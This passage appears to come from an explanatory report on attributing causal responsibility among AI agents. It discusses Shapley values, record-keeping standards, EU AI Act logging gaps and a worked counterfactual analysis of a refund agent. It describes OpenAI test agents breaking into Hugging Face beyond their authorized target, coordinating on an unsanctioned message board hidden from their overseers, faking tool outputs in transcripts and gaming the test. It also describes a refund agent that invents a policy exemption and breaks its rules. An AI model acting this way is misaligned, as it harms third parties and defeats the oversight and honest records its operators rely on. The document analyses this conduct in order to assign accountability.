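Removing one agent from a group may change nothing, just as removing one of two statements may change nothing. If 700 agents attack a company and any one would have been enough, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/700. This correctly measures how far the outcome was from depending on a single agent, but it would be absurd to conclude that almost nobody was responsible.

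*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) takes into account what each agent could have done instead. In its example, two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, so the lowest possible chance of a crash was 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. This leaves 0.88 of responsibility to divide between the cars. Shapley values assign 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first had a better chance of stopping. Mu and Najib do not present this as a theory of moral responsibility.

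A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and about 700 later joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

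One agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and the next day it discovered how to extract files with a malicious dataset. Another later ran its own code on the company's servers. Other agents might have made the same discoveries soon afterwards, which weakens the case for treating these two as the culprits.

The group reinvented other things too. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software that hosted an earlier message board, and the switch erased the board's messages. By the evening of July 8, agents in new runs were communicating through the same software again. The erasure was close to a removal test for the idea of a shared board, although nobody designed it as one. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that another was already in use. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately, and at least three apparently faked the output of their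 tools before another agent published the technique that spread.

METR's investigators read transcripts, traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and used AI classifiers to search about 1,300 transcripts. They did not measure what would have happened without any particular agent, and they describe no resampling or replay of the agents' decisions. They also could not query the internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Their findings are therefore good evidence about the order of events and the reasons the agents wrote down, but weaker evidence about causes. For instance, a classifier labeled 97 of 100 agents as showing an interest in how the test was scored when they joined the attack. This figure counts apparent motives, and METR had no time to check the labels in detail. METR's scores for the importance of messages are also a classifier's ratings of how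 much each reader changed course.

The conditions all the agents shared look like better candidates for a but-for cause than any single agent does. Perhaps 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents also shared a software store through which they could notice each other. METR thinks the test contributed to the behavior in these ways, but how the behavior arose in training was outside its scope.

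Showing that an agent broke a rule is easier here than showing that it caused the attack. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent that knew this and attacked anyway broke a rule, whether or not the attack would have gone ahead without that agent. Dividing the blame among 700 agents hardly matters for deciding who is answerable outside the group, because one company was running them all.

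### What to record

The break-in also shows how records can fail. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some tool calls, so the transcripts showed false results or even commands that never ran. The fakes METR found were small tests. A signature would have proved who wrote an entry, but not that the command in it ran. The agents also communicated through a channel not intended for communication, whereas Audita assumes that all influence between agents passes through the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and even a perfect log can't be replayed without the model.

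Mahale sets out twelve requirements for records that would support causal attribution, grouped into levels.

| Level | What an investigator can do | What the provider records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconstruct the run | The order and type of every step, its inputs and outputs, and the rule that defines the outcome |
| 2 | Replay the run with one step changed | The source of every random draw, the model's word probabilities, the software and hardware versions, each tool's side effects, and any outside data the tools read |
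| 3 | Defend the result against a challenge | Who holds each part of the record, the direction of every effect, and how many cases the analysis excluded, with logs kept as long as the technical documentation |

Each random draw should depend only on the run, the step and the number of the repeat. This adds no overhead if engineers build it in from the start, but they can't add it afterwards. Storing the word probabilities adds the most overhead. The shop should label its refund tool as having real effects, or a replay might refund the customer again. No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale says only that it would make attribution possible, not that the attribution would be accurate.

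European law currently has a gap here. By Mahale's account, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions, including decisions about creditworthiness, the right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. Article 12 requires such systems to keep logs, but an amendment passed in July 2026 postponed that requirement for them until 2 December 2027. If Alice's bank were in the EU, she could ask it today why it turned her down, but the Act would not yet require anyone to have kept a log of the decision.

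The logging duty will only partly close the gap. For credit decisions, the Act sets no minimum content for the logs, and providers must keep them for at least six months but must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Mahale also doesn't read Article 86 as a right to know which component caused a decision. Refund decisions are probably outside the high-risk categories, so the shop would need its own reasons to keep good records.

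### A model finding for the refund case

The finding below extends the invented example with sample sizes, so that each number has an uncertainty. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

The agent issued a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. In sentence 3 of its reasoning, it wrote that loyal customers may be exempt from the policy. No such exemption exists, and no later sentence in the recorded trace repeats the idea. Sentence 3 was a cause of the refund under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The causal model had three variables: whether sentence 3 states the idea, whether a later sentence states it, and whether the agent issues the refund. The investigator kept the later statement absent, as in the recorded run. Before seeing the results, she decided to count a refund rate of at least 90% as "the refund follows". Sentence 3 is also a cause under the NESS test along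 the actual path.

| Condition | Refunds | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 3 in place | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% | 94–96% |
| Sentence 3 replaced, later text free to change | 1,815 of 2,000 | 91% | 89–92% |
| Idea blocked in the whole trace | 145 of 400 | 36% | 32–41% |
| Idea blocked, and the line about nine years removed | 60 of 400 | 15% | 12–19% |

> Replacing sentence 3 alone lowered the refund rate by only about 4 percentage points (3 to 6), because the agent wrote the idea again in 95% of those rollouts (94–96%). Blocking the idea throughout lowered the rate by 59 points (54 to 64), so it would have prevented about 62% of refunds like this one (57–67%), and the others would probably have happened anyway. The investigator read all 400 traces with the idea blocked and found no paraphrase of it. Without blocking, the idea stayed absent in only 100 of 2,000 rollouts, so the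 59-point effect depends on text that the agent rarely writes and is best treated as a bound. Of those 100 rollouts, 10 ended in a refund (6–17%), a lower rate than the 36% with blocking, largely because the agent had opened the policy page in 80 of them. The line about the customer's nine years with the shop affected the refund even when the agent could not write down the exemption. The investigator recommends testing a version of the record without that line, since she has not measured how often the idea would then appear. The agent's instructions forbade refunds outside the policy, so it broke a rule that applied to it. The investigator does not claim that replacing sentence 3 alone would have prevented this refund, that the written idea was the only influence on the decision, that the agent knew the exemption did not exist, that the same rates hold for other customers or other versions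 of the agent, or that anyone, including the shop and the developer, is legally liable.
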